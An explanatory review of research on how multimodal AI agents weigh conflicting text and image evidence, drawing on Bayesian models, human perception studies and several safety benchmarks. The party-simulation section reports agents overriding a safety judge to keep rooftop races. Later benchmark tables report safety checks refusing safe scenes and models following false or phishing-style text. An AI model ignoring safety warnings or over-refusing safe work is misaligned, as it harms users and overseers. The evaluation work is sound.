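# Whether generative agents can be trusted to weigh evidence across text, images and other modalities

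## What it means to weigh evidence from text, images and sound

A generative agent is a computer program in which a language model perceives its surroundings, remembers, plans and acts over many steps. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Generative Agents*, where they used the model behind ChatGPT to run twenty-five characters in a small simulated town. Each character had a memory stream, a running list of its experiences in plain sentences. The program retrieved the most relevant, recent and important entries, and the language model turned them into broader conclusions and plans for the day. Characters could change their plans in response to events, for example by turning off the stove when their breakfast was burning.

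The word "agent" now covers much more than game characters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems that pursue goals using tools such as memory, a computer interface and web browsers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines them as systems that work with little to no human oversight, for example when they create files or act on the web.

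Many agents take in more than one modality, meaning a kind of input such as text, images, sound or video. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) defines an agent as multimodal if its observations or its actions include a non-textual channel that the underlying model handles natively. This definition excludes a program that receives only a written description of a picture. The most common model of this kind is the vision-language model, which takes text and images together and answers in text.

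An agent with several modalities can face a cross-modal conflict, in which two modalities support different answers to the same question. Suppose an agent schedules deliveries for a warehouse and must decide whether to send a van to the rear gate. A photo from the yard camera shows the gate closed, but the caretaker has just sent a message that it is open. The agent needs a way to weigh each input by how reliable it is on this occasion, rather than always ranking one modality above the other, because the photo may be sharp or foggy and the caretaker may be standing at the gate or guessing from home.

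### The rule for combining evidence

Probability theory supplies one in Bayes' rule, which describes how a belief should change with new evidence. The rule starts from the prior, which is what the agent would answer before seeing any evidence. Suppose the prior odds that the gate is open are even, 1 to 1. The agent then estimates how much more likely each input would be if the gate were open than if it were closed. Suppose such a message is nine times as likely to arrive when the gate is open, so the text favours "open" by 9 to 1. The camera is far away and the light is poor, and a photo like this one is four times as likely when the gate is closed, so the image favours "closed" by 4 to 1. Multiplying the prior odds by these two ratios, 1 × 9 × 1/4, gives odds of 2.25 to 1 for "open", a probability of 69%.

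Researchers usually do the same sum with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. On this scale independent pieces of evidence add up:

log-odds with both inputs = prior + text evidence + image evidence

In natural logarithms, the log odds that the gate is open are 0 + 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, which is 2.25 to 1 again. A microphone at the gate would add another term. If the recording favoured "closed" by 2 to 1, the odds for "open" would fall to 1.125 to 1, a probability of 53%.

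Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) derive this sum for vision-language models in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, and then put an integration weight in front of each modality's evidence. The weight is the factor by which a model scales that evidence up or down when it combines several inputs. An observer whose weights are both 1 is "calibrated" in their terms, because each modality shifts the log-odds as much in combination as it does alone. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) use the same standard in *The Illusion of Grounding*, where the ideal observer also has a weight of 1 for text and 1 for image. (The weights that both papers go on to fit to actual models depart from 1.)

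A wrong weight can reverse the answer even when the gate, the photo and the message stay the same. If the agent gives the photo a weight of 2, the photo's odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, the combined odds become 9 to 16, and the probability of "open" drops from 69% to 36%.

Sources with equal weights can differ in influence. In the example both weights are 1, but the message moves the answer further than the photo does because it carries stronger evidence. If fog reduces the photo's evidence to 1.5 to 1 for "closed", the odds for "open" rise to 6 to 1, or 86%, even though the photo's weight is still 1. Barua and colleagues make the general point that, in a choice between categories, a less reliable source contributes weaker evidence and no separate adjustment for reliability is necessary.

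The rule also differs from following whichever source is more confident. An agent that relied on the message alone would put "open" at 90%, while a calibrated agent would put it at 69%. Both would answer "open", but the first would expect a wasted trip one time in ten, when the true figure is nearly one in three. The difference matters for an agent that acts on its conclusions, since at 69% it may well be worth asking the caretaker for a fresh photo.

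The prior should be counted only once. If the rear gate is closed three days out of four, the prior odds for "open" are 1 to 3, and the same message and photo now give odds of 0.75 to 1, or a 43% probability that the gate is open. The message alone would give odds of 3 to 1 and the photo alone 1 to 12, but both figures already include the prior. Multiplying them counts the prior twice, so one copy has to be divided out. For this reason, the formula that Barua and colleagues test adds the two single-modality log-odds and subtracts the prior log-odds.

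### Shared origins and plain falsehoods

The addition is valid only if the inputs are independent once the true answer is fixed. If the gate is in fact closed, for example, the chance that the caretaker is mistaken must not depend on whether the photo is misleading. A caption written from the photo fails this condition completely. Suppose someone looks at the dim picture and types "rear gate closed" underneath. The photo favours "closed" by 4 to 1 and the caption appears to do the same, so an agent that adds both gets 16 to 1. Combined with the caretaker's message, that gives 9 to 16 for "open", the same result as if the agent had counted the photo twice. The caption adds no information to the picture, so the right answer is still 69% for "open".

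An agent with a memory could count the same evidence twice. It may look at a photo, store a sentence about it, and later retrieve that sentence alongside the same photo, treating the sentence as independent evidence.

The difficulty also affects the experiments. Basavaraj and Chandel pair photographs with documents. Most of the correct documents are captions of the same photographs, and the false ones are copies of the correct ones with the key word replaced. Their formula treats the picture and the document as independent. That is a defensible description of how a model handles two inputs that arrive separately, but it leaves open whether the model would discount a document if it could tell where the document came from.

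Another limit is that legibility, how clearly a source states an answer, differs from credibility, how likely the source is to be right. Text has an advantage in legibility. Barua and colleagues note that in their own materials, the text states the answer while the image must be interpreted. But a false statement can be just as legible as a true one.

The gate example shows that an agent with perfectly calibrated weights can still reach the wrong probability. The 9 to 1 figure was for a caretaker who looks at the gate and reports correctly nine times out of ten. Now suppose that half of all such messages come from an automatic template that reads "gate open" whatever the state of the gate. A "gate open" message then arrives on 95% of the days when the gate is open and 55% of the days when it is closed, so it is worth only about 1.7 to 1. Combining it with the photo gives a 30% probability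 that the gate is open. The words on the screen are the same in both cases, and an agent that treats them as 9 to 1 evidence will arrive at 69% instead.

"Ideal" therefore has a narrow meaning in this research. Evidence strength is how far one modality, shown alone, moves a model towards an answer, and an unreliable source may move a model too far. Weights of 1 show that the model combines its own readings consistently, but the readings themselves may not be sensible. Neither answer counts as correct in the task that Barua and colleagues built, so the task cannot test whether a model trusts a source as much as it should. An agent at work has to decide how much to trust a source, and it will often need information from outside the message, such as who sent it and how.

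### Perception failure and weighting failure

When an agent sends the van to a closed gate, the cause may be a perception failure or a weighting failure. In a perception failure, the model errs because it could not read the input correctly. The gate may have occupied only a few grey pixels, so the photo alone left the model undecided and it was reasonable to go with the message. In a weighting failure, the model errs even though it can read the input correctly in isolation. It identifies the closed gate when shown only the photo, but follows the message when given both. A better camera or image encoder would help with the first kind of failure but do little for the second.

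The final answer alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. Suppose two models both put "open" at 36%, or odds of 9 to 16, when they have the message and the photo. One might read the photo as 4 to 1 for "closed" and give it double weight, while the other might read it as 16 to 1 and weigh it correctly. Given only the photo, the first will put "closed" at 80% and the second at 94%. Separate tests of each modality are needed because the combined answer mixes the prior, the strength of each input and the weights.

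Basavaraj and Chandel measure this by asking the same question in four ways: with the photo and no document, with the document and a blank grey image, with a blank image and no document (which gives the prior), and with both photo and document. They ask each version with the two answer options in both orders, because some models lean towards whichever option comes first. They then compare the four log-odds to get the weights. They call a weighting failure on a single item an integration error, and count one when the model's choice with both inputs contradicts the sum of its evidence from each input alone. They point out that this definition does not penalise a model for following clear text over an image it cannot make out.

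A simpler test checks whether the model answers correctly from the image alone and wrongly once the text is added. This is useful, but it also flags models that weigh the evidence correctly. If the gate is in fact closed, the calibrated agent at the start of this section would fail the test, because it answers "closed" from the photo alone and "open" with the message, even though both weights were 1. The finer test needs the model's probabilities, which are not always available. Basavaraj and Chandel could not run it on Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closed model from Google, because the interface they used returned answers without probabilities.

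### How people combine their senses

The method of measuring each source alone and then predicting the combination comes from the study of human perception. Psychologists long explained conflicts between the senses by saying that one sense, usually sight, overrides the other. For example, a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet because the audience sees the puppet's mouth move.

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested a different explanation with sight and touch. Four observers judged the height of a raised bar, about 55 mm tall, which they could see through stereo glasses and feel between finger and thumb using two force-feedback devices. The experimenters first measured each sense separately, testing sight at four levels of visual noise. People could reliably tell bars apart by touch when their heights differed by about 8.5%. By sight, they needed a difference of 4% with a clean image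 and 20% with the noisiest one. Ernst and Banks then made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm and asked observers which of two bars was taller.

The best combined estimate of a quantity such as height is an average that weights each sense in proportion to its reliability, the inverse of its variance. The thresholds above give sight a weight of about 82% with the clean image and about 15% with the noisiest. People's judgements followed these predictions closely, so they judged almost as if by sight alone with the clean image and almost as if by touch alone with the noisiest. Their combined judgements were also more precise than judgements by either sense alone, by about as much as the theory predicts. The level of noise changed at random from trial to trial, so the observers must have adjusted the weights within the one second for which they saw and felt each bar.

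These shares add up to 1, whereas the calibrated weights for the gate are 1 each. Both follow from Bayes' rule. In an average, the shares have to reflect reliability because an estimate of "57 mm" does not show how uncertain it is, but log-odds already include that uncertainty. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) applies the averaging rule to language models that estimate a quantity from text and image, so its weights are not comparable with those from Barua and colleagues.

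Alais and Burr (2004) found much the same for sight and sound in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*. Their observers located brief blobs of light and clicks. When the blobs were small and sharp, sight dominated, producing the ventriloquist effect. When the blobs were blurred over about 60 degrees, the effect reversed, and the click determined where people saw the light. At intermediate blur, people perceived the average position. When the two senses were about equally good, theory predicts that combining them should improve precision by a factor of 1.414 over the average of the two, and the improvement across six observers was 1.425. This agreement holds for the group, but only two of the six observers showed a statistically significant gain over their better sense.

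People do not weigh the senses optimally in every experiment, however. Battaglia, Jacobs and Aslin (2003), in *Bayesian integration of visual and auditory signals for spatial localization*, had ten subjects locate events by sight and sound at five levels of visual noise. The weight subjects gave to sight fell from about 0.8 to roughly 0.5 as the noise grew, but at every level it was higher than the optimal rule predicts. Alais and Burr suspected that the procedure was responsible. The conflict between sight and sound always ran in the same direction, which may have led subjects to recalibrate one sense against the other. Alais and Burr's own observers had also practised extensively on the sounds, and the two researchers could not say which difference mattered. Either way, a fixed bias towards one modality can exist alongside sensitivity to reliability, and a test that records only which modality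 has more influence would miss one of the two.

These results may not carry over to agents, because the conflicts in the laboratory were small. None of the observers Ernst and Banks questioned had noticed that sight and touch disagreed. Ernst and Banks suggest that with larger discrepancies, people might discount one of the senses altogether. The conflict is larger when a message describes a gate as open and a photo shows it closed. Basavaraj and Chandel gave their models thousands of similar contradictions between text and image, but did not put the same questions to people.

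## Five simulated partygoers with unsafe plans

The language model behind the characters in Park and colleagues' simulated town accepted only text, so the characters received everything that happened around them as sentences. The program represented the town as a tree, with the whole world at the root, houses and shops as branches, and objects such as tables and bookshelves as leaves. Each character remembered only the parts of the tree it had visited, as it had found them.

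The program runs each character through a cycle of storing memories, retrieving them, reflecting and planning. Retrieval is necessary because a full record of a character's life would not fit into the text the model could read at once. The program also writes the character's conclusions and plans back into memory, where they influence later behaviour. In one run, a user gave a single character the wish to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over the next two simulated days, the characters passed on the invitation, asked each other out and turned up together at the right time. The characters' most common errors were failing to retrieve a relevant memory, embellishing one, and speaking too formally.

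Park and colleagues judged their characters on believability. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation in Generative Agent Social Simulations*, Gonzalez, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) ask whether such agents can be trusted when they also receive images. They gave the agents plans for a night out that included dangerous activities and counted how many of those activities the agents replaced with safe ones.

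### A night in 600 steps

The team first posted the study in October 2025. Their dataset has 1,000 scenarios with safe and unsafe plans, which they sorted into 21 categories of danger. The food and drink category, for example, has 93 unsafe plans, six of them about drinking too much. The team chose stock photos to match the plans' text.

Each simulation puts five agents in a student house with a bar, a dance floor, a kitchen and bedrooms. An agent perceives only the room it is in. Its personality has three layers: permanent traits (such as "extroverted"), stable knowledge about itself (it enjoys dancing) and passing states (it feels overwhelmed). It also has a preferred arrival time and a rate at which its social energy runs down. The night lasts from 7 pm to 5 am, in 600 steps of one minute. Each agent's plan holds one activity per hour, so it can contain at most eleven unsafe ones. The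 team wrote every starting plan to include unsafe activities, and an initial check sets aside harmless entries such as arriving at the party.

Every 50 steps, each agent reviews its plan. For each activity, it considers the description, the photo and its own memories, and decides whether the activity is dangerous. If so, it proposes a replacement for that hour. A separate language model, the judge, then decides whether the replacement is safe, and the program stores the new plan in the agent's memory. In one example, the plan for the hour after midnight was to jump from a rooftop into a pool ("Hurl yourself down and splash into the pool below"). The agent recognised the danger and proposed relaxing beside the pool instead, and the judge approved.

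The team ran eight scenarios with each of three models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and the small open model Qwen-VL-2B. They report the share of unsafe activities each model had converted into safe ones by the end, and the average number of unsafe activities per plan.

| Model | Unsafe activities converted | Unsafe at the start | Unsafe at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 7.5 | 2.3 |
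| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen-VL-2B | 58% | 10 | 5 |

The falls in the last two columns amount to 69%, 44% and 50%, several points below the conversion rates, perhaps because the team averaged over agents and scenarios differently. Claude is well ahead on both measures. The three-point gap in conversion rate between GPT-4o mini and Qwen-VL-2B is too small to rank them on eight scenarios, especially as results varied so much between scenarios. Claude converted 98% of the activities involving fire and heat, while GPT-4o mini converted only 20% of those that combined several risks.

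The models also differed in when they changed their plans. Claude removed most of the danger early and GPT-4o mini worked gradually, but Qwen-VL-2B changed almost nothing until about step 450. By then it was 2:30 a.m. in the simulation, and only the activities for 3, 4 and 5 a.m. remained. The number of unsafe activities still fell by about five. If the curve was really flat until then, some of the corrected activities must have been scheduled for hours that had already passed, and an agent would get the same credit for correcting a rooftop jump after the fact as for correcting it in time.

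### Reasons for keeping or changing a plan

A conversion does not always mean that the agent noticed a danger. GPT-4o mini changed one activity because the scene was supposed to be on a beach but the photo showed a castle at night. The researchers note that it made this revision to make the text and image consistent, not for safety. If the replacement happens to be harmless, such a change affects the final score in the same way as one made because the agent recognised a risk. The case also shows that the photos were imperfectly matched to the text. Claude, by contrast, replaced juggling cocktails with clinking glasses because juggling them was unsafe. Qwen-VL-2B kept an activity in which someone retrieves a beer can from near the edge of a roof, because it fit the rooftop party.

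In one simulation examined in detail, the agents were talking about racing across rooftops at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the review kept the races each time. The recorded reasons were that the races fitted the goal of having fun, the cheering made them more exciting, and they continued the evening's theme. The judge had already flagged other activities, such as flipping burgers on the edge of the roof, but the planner overrode those warnings because they did not suit the social situation. At about step 400, the judge called jumping between rooftops extremely dangerous. After this, the plan changed and the conversation turned to concerts and food.

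In this run, the agents' reasons for keeping the danger came from text: their personalities, conversation and memories. None of the recorded reasons mentions a photo. A visual explanation is more plausible in another rooftop case, where an agent judged it safe to sit on the edge of a roof telling stories and the judge overruled it. The researchers attribute the mistake to misleading multimodal context and the agent's narrow reasoning about that one activity, but they do not show what the agent would have decided without the photo.

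The study also measured how receptive the agents were to each other. One accepted about a third of the approaches it received from a particular partner, while another accepted only 8% from the same partner. The team suggest that frequent contact with receptive agents could spread both safe and unsafe plans faster. This is a conjecture, because the acceptance rate covers greetings and attempts to start a conversation, and does not measure how often an agent took up a dangerous proposal. In *Does Safety Molt?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa tested the effect of social settings more directly, though for a different risk. They found that privacy violations by language models nearly doubled when the models moved from isolated tests to lasting social settings, and that leaks spread from agent to agent.

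### The claim that agents overtrust images

Gonzalez and colleagues report in their abstract that agents accepted 45% of unsafe actions when the actions were paired with misleading visual cues. They interpret this as a strong tendency to overtrust visual content. If they are right, the agents give images too much weight, and designers should make them rely more on text.

To establish this, an experiment would have to show that agents accept fewer unsafe actions when the photo is missing or different. The October 2025 version describes no condition in which the team removed or swapped the photos. It is also unclear how the photos were misleading, since the team selected them to match the text. A picture of people laughing on a roof may make a rooftop party look attractive, but it does not contradict a plan to hold one.

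The 45% may simply be what remains after subtracting the 55% success rate for correcting unsafe plans, which the abstract also gives. This is an inference, since the researchers do not say how they arrived at the 45%. If it is correct, the figure counts all the unsafe activities that survived the reviews, whatever the reason, including the rooftop races that the agents kept because they were fun. It would also depend heavily on the model. The 55% rate is for GPT-4o mini, the default model in the study, and the same subtraction gives 25% for Claude and 42% for Qwen-VL-2B.

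An acceptance rate of 45% with photos can't show how the photos affected the agents without a text-only rate for comparison. If the same agents had accepted 20% of the unsafe activities from the text alone, the photos would have more than doubled the rate, which would support a claim of overtrust. If they had accepted 45%, the photos would have made no difference on average. If they had accepted 70%, the photos would have made them more careful, and the right advice to a designer would be the opposite of the advice for overtrust.

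In their conclusion, the researchers offer another explanation, which is that agents often struggle to interpret the visual context fully and that this limits their ability to detect danger. That would be a perception failure, and a conversion rate cannot distinguish it from excessive reliance on the photo.

The study appeared again in July 2026 in the proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The new abstract repeats the 55% and the 45% but also mentions more than 600,000 simulation steps. At 600 steps each, 1,000 plans would produce that many, whereas eight runs with three models would produce 14,400. Either the team ran far more simulations for the later version or the figure describes the whole dataset. It would be surprising if the percentages stayed the same after so many more simulations. The team have released their code, so other researchers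 could run the comparison without photos.

### One request with two pictures

An earlier test, *Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), did change the picture while keeping the words the same. It uses requests that are harmless in one place and dangerous in another. A user who asks how to practise running may be on a clean path or at the edge of a cliff. One who asks how to swing a baseball bat may be on a field or inside a shop. The model should help in the safe setting and point out the danger in the unsafe one.

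The benchmark has 1,960 request-image pairs, half showing a safe setting and half an unsafe one. For the 1,200 chat examples, GPT-4o proposed activities and dangerous settings, the team searched the web for pictures of those settings, and three researchers checked the results. The other 760 examples are instructions to a household robot, such as to turn on a microwave with a knife in it.

All eight models mostly did as the user asked, whatever the picture showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of them, showed caution in 43.5% of the dangerous chat settings and 5.2% of the safe ones, so the picture clearly affected its answers, though too little. GPT-4o showed caution in 19.8% of the dangerous settings and 1.2% of the safe ones. The five open models, each with about seven billion parameters, showed caution in between 1.7% and 7.8% of the dangerous chat settings. No model responded appropriately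 to more than 13.4% of the dangerous household tasks. Claude scored 64.0% over the whole benchmark, where guessing would give 50%.

These models gave the picture too little influence, whereas Gonzalez and colleagues claim the reverse about their partygoers. One model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was tested in both studies. Both results could still be true because the tasks differ. In the party study, the words alone often reveal the danger, as with the jump from the roof, while the requests that Zhou and colleagues use seem harmless without the picture.

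For the same reason, adding log-odds gives the wrong answer for such requests, because the sum requires each input to be separate evidence about the same question. A question about running and a photo of a cliff each seem harmless, so adding their separate evidence of danger gives roughly zero, even though the combination is dangerous. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) requires the typical hazards in its benchmark to pair text and an image that are each harmless alone but unsafe together. A second set of examples in the benchmark measures whether models are too sensitive. Tests of this kind show whether a model combines its inputs at all, but they do not provide an integration weight for each modality.

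To find the cause of the errors, Zhou and colleagues also asked models to classify the user's intention as safe or unsafe with the image alone, with the model's own caption, and with an accurate caption written by a person. Accurate captions helped the open models most, so part of their problem was perception. But in the chat examples, the open models also did better with their own captions. Sometimes an open model included the decisive detail in its caption but ignored it when judging the request from the image alone, which comes close to a weighting failure. Reading the picture was not a major obstacle for the commercial models in the chat examples.

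In the household tasks, the models' own captions made their judgements worse because the captions were full of irrelevant detail. Zhou and colleagues then had one agent name the object to check and another judge the danger. With this arrangement, GPT-4o was right in 69.0% of cases. Supplying the correct object to check raised this to 82.2%, and supplying the correct observation of that object raised it to 87.1%. So GPT-4o lost more accuracy by choosing the wrong object than by misreading the object it checked, and about one judgement in eight was wrong even when it was given the correct observation.

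Asking explicitly about safety helped every model recognise more of the dangerous situations, but it also led the models to see danger in safe ones. The plan review at the party includes such a question, so some of the agents' revisions may have been false alarms. The reported results cannot settle this, because an agent that replaced every activity in its plan would convert 100% of the unsafe ones, and the study does not report how often agents changed safe activities.

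An explicit review may also overstate how well an agent handles hazards when nobody asks about them. In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca reports that eleven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Gemini families were better at identifying kitchen hazards when questioned than at removing them while planning a household task.

### Faces that contradict the words

A later social simulation, *Can Agents Read the Room?* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), used much newer models and did include runs without pictures. It is based on 240 scenes from the first season of the television series *Friends*. The agents play the characters and see a group picture and a portrait of each person. An image-editing program changes the portraits as moods change. In one scene, Chandler says he is fine but his face and posture show that he is unhappy, and Monica has to respond to what she sees.

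An agent receives a written description of its own mood, but must judge the moods of others from their words and portraits. Wan and colleagues ran each scene in two ways. The agent either described the visible expressions and gestures in writing and then used that description to reason, or worked directly from the images. Three language models then judged how well each character had completed its tasks.

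The seven models averaged 49.6 out of 100 on adapting to other characters' signals when they used their own descriptions of the images, and 31.2 when they used the images themselves. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 71.8 with descriptions and 34.1 with images. Poor vision can hardly explain this, because people who checked its descriptions in ten scenes rated them 2.94 out of 3. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote much weaker descriptions (2.09) and gained only 6.5 points from them.

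Wan and colleagues conclude that a model may recover a social cue when asked to describe it, yet still use it poorly when it arrives as an image. The open models of Zhou and colleagues behaved similarly in chat. However, asking for a description also prompts the agent to attend to faces and gestures, and this reminder may account for some of the benefit. Giving the agent the same reminder without having it write anything down would help separate the two explanations.

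Agents given pictures, in either form, did better than agents given text alone at adapting to others and at reaching outcomes that depended on visible cues. This suggests that images did not mostly mislead these agents. But the scenes come from a single comedy series, and two of the three judges, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, were also models under test. The tasks concern tact and persuasion, so they do not show whether these newer models would leave rooftop races in their plans.

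### What a decisive version would vary

The three models in the study are old or small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, and Qwen-VL-2B has about two billion parameters. Repeating the study with current models would be useful, but it would not settle the question about images unless the design also changed.

The main change to the experiment would be to give agents the same activity with different photos: the original, none, one that makes the place look safe, and one that makes the danger plain. Other experiments already change one modality at a time, in questions about photographs and in tasks on a computer screen. The agent should judge each photo alone as well, so that researchers don't mistake a failure to see the edge of the roof for trust in the photo. Half of the plans should be safe, to measure false alarms.

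The photo has to stay the same throughout a simulation run. An agent can store what it sees at eight o'clock as a sentence in its memory and retrieve it at midnight, so removing the photo halfway would leave part of its influence in place. The agents also talk to one another, so five agents in one house do not provide five independent results. Even if every activity were independent, distinguishing an acceptance rate of 45% from one of 35% with the usual statistical confidence would take about 375 activities per condition, and one run supplies at most 55. Eight runs therefore provide weak evidence for comparing models, and comparing four kinds of photo would take many more runs.

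People should also check a sample of the judge's rulings, because the conversion rate depends on which plans another language model classifies as safe. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) argues more broadly that simulations built on language models have revived old concerns about their empirical basis.

*HazardArena* (2026), a benchmark for robots, contains a small test with much of this structure. As a safety check, a vision-language model receives the written instruction, the picture of the scene, or both, and then allows or refuses the robot's planned action.

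| Model used as safety check | Input | Dangerous scenes refused | Safe scenes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | text and image | 86.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | text only | 100% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | image only | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | text and image | 83.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | text only | 91.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | image only | 24.2% | 12.6% |

With the image alone, the smaller model refused everything, which would be a perfect result in a test that contained only dangerous scenes. With text alone it missed none of the dangers. Adding the image to the text made it miss 13.3% of them, but also halved its refusals of safe scenes. The difference between its refusal rates for dangerous and safe scenes grew slightly, from 69.6 to 71.7 points. The larger model shows the same pattern, with the difference growing from 66.6 to 69.5 points. The image therefore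 made both models more permissive and also slightly better at telling danger from safety. In a study that starts only from unsafe plans, this could look like overtrust in images, because the results would include the extra missed dangers but not the reduction in false alarms.

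## A photograph paired with a false description

The simplest controlled test keeps the picture and the question fixed and adds a text that supports a different answer, which is the kind of comparison the party study lacked. In MMCD, one of the benchmarks in *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026), the pictures show plain coloured shapes. One item asks for the colour of a star and includes the caption "an image of a green star", although the star in the picture is another colour. Researchers count how often a model gives the answer supported by the picture and how often it gives the one supported by the text. This measures the model's modality preference, which is how often, or how strongly, it follows one modality when two conflict.

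### Three texts for every picture

Deng, Cao and colleagues published a large test of this kind in *Words or Vision* (March 2025) and concluded that vision-language models have "blind faith in text". They used 5,500 questions: 1,000 about everyday photos, 1,000 about scanned documents, 1,000 about mathematics with figures, and 2,500 about which brand a web page belongs to.

Each question came with three texts. The matching text contained enough information to answer correctly without the picture. The corrupted text was equally informative but led to a wrong answer. The irrelevant text was a Wikipedia passage unrelated to the picture or the question. GPT-4o wrote the matching and corrupted texts in pairs, with similar sentence structure. The matching texts are an important control, because a model that rejected every text would look perfect in a test with only false ones. The prompt warned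 the models that the text might contain errors.

To measure the preference, the team asked each question with the picture alone, with the text alone and with both. They kept the cases in which the first two answers differed and calculated:

text preference ratio = answers that follow the text ÷ (answers that follow the text + answers that follow the picture)

If a model follows the text in 60 out of 100 such cases, follows the picture in 20 and gives some other answer in 20, its ratio is 75% (60 out of 80), because the ratio excludes the 20 other answers.

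Ten models took the test, all from 2024, so their scores are now history. These are some of the results for everyday photos:

| Model | Accuracy, picture only | Accuracy with corrupted text | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
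| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |

"Blind faith" is a fair description of LLaVA-NeXT-7B. When its readings of the picture and the text disagreed, it followed the text in 86.3% of cases where the text was correct and 85.5% where it was false. The phrase fits Claude Sonnet poorly, since false descriptions did not lower that model's accuracy. The ratio can understate the effect of false text. Qwen2-VL-7B seldom adopted the text's answer, yet its accuracy fell by 35 points, probably because many of its answers matched neither source.

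The preference also depended on the task. GPT-4o followed corrupted text in 49% of the decided cases in mathematics but fewer than 1% on web pages. In the web page task, the models saw a screenshot and the page's code, and the corrupted code contained a false brand name of the kind that phishing sites insert to avoid detection. The false name barely affected GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet, but the open model Molmo-7B-D fell from 87.4% to 41.4%.

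Larger versions of LLaVA-NeXT followed false text less often, though the 34-billion-parameter version still followed it in two-thirds of cases. Instructions made little difference. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average text preference from 16.8% to 14.2%. Phi-3.5, a small model from Microsoft, followed the text more often when it came before the picture.

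Deng and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the preference. Suppose a model trains on N examples of text alone and M examples that combine text with pictures, and let ε be the error that comes from the difference between the two kinds of data. Their upper bound on the model's expected error with multimodal inputs contains the term N/(N+M) × ε, while the bound for text alone contains M/(N+M) × ε. With nine text examples for every multimodal one, the terms are 0.9ε and 0.1ε. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for multimodal inputs, which might lead models to favour text. But a higher upper bound doesn't necessarily mean a higher actual error, and a model that handles pictures badly doesn't necessarily favour the text when the two conflict.

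Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, worked better than instructions. The team used 1,000 examples, divided equally among text-only questions, ordinary picture questions and picture questions with each kind of text. With corrupted text, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 50.8% to 82.7%.

However, fine-tuning lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy with a correct description from 92.8% to 87.0%. Its fine-tuned scores with no text, matching text, corrupted text and irrelevant text all lay between 82.7% and 87.0%, so the model had become robust largely by ignoring the description, whether it was true or false. The benefit also carried over poorly to mathematics, where LLaVA-NeXT-7B's average accuracy over the three kinds of text rose by less than one point.

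### Conflicts that every model can read

A model may follow a false description because it cannot make out the photo, which would be a perception failure. To rule this out, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, built MC2, a benchmark of 2,000 conflicting photo-text pairs that even weak models can interpret. They took photos with known questions and answers, and had DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini write texts that fit the scene but support a different answer. Weak models such as LLaVA-1.5-7B then screened the items, and three people checked each one. According to the team, every model they tested answers more than 95% of the questions correctly when given only the photo or only the text.

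Each question offers two answers, one from the picture and one from the text, and each model gets it twice with the options in opposite orders. If a model's answer changes with the order, the pair does not count towards either modality.

The study covered 18 models in its first version and 20 in the version of February 2026. Most followed the text more often than the picture. On a sample of 100 conflicts, LLaVA-1.5-7B followed the picture in 13.9% of the decided cases and LLaVA-OneVision-7B in 24.6%. Two newer families, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, followed the picture more often than the text, with 56.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 52.3% for InternVL3-14B. In all five families tested at several sizes, larger models followed the picture more often.

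These averages don't show how much a single model can vary by topic. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the text in only 12.8% of conflicts about sports but in 68.8% of those about sentiment. A user told that the model generally follows the image would expect the wrong behaviour in conflicts about sentiment.

Qwen2-VL-7B, an older model, followed the picture in most of the decided cases in Deng and colleagues' test with everyday photos, but in only 15.3% of conflicts in MC2, which also used everyday photos. These results are hard to reconcile, but the studies differ in several ways that could matter. Deng and colleagues warned the models about errors in the text and let them answer freely, while MC2 offers two fixed options and contains only items that weak models can read.

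Even the careful selection in MC2 does not make the photo and the text equally strong evidence, because high accuracy shows that the evidence points the right way, but not how strongly. A calibrated model can be right from the photo alone and still follow the text when the text is stronger evidence. When Zhang, Ma and colleagues added noise to the photos, the models favoured the text more, and when they added spelling mistakes to the text, the models favoured the photos more, although they could still read the damaged input on its own.

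The team also changed the model's preference. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to rely on the picture raised the share of conflicts in which it did so from 15.3% to 32.3%. A second method, steering, raised it to 48.1%. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity when it was told to rely on the picture and again when it was told to rely on the text. They then added the difference to the activity in one layer while the model answered.

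Whether it was more useful to steer a model towards the picture or the text depended on the task. Steering Qwen2-VL-7B towards the picture improved its score from 6.0 to 18.4 on a set of questions accompanied by false texts. For translation between English and Turkish aided by a picture, steering Qwen2.5-VL-7B towards the text worked better, because the model otherwise added details from the picture that did not belong in the translation.

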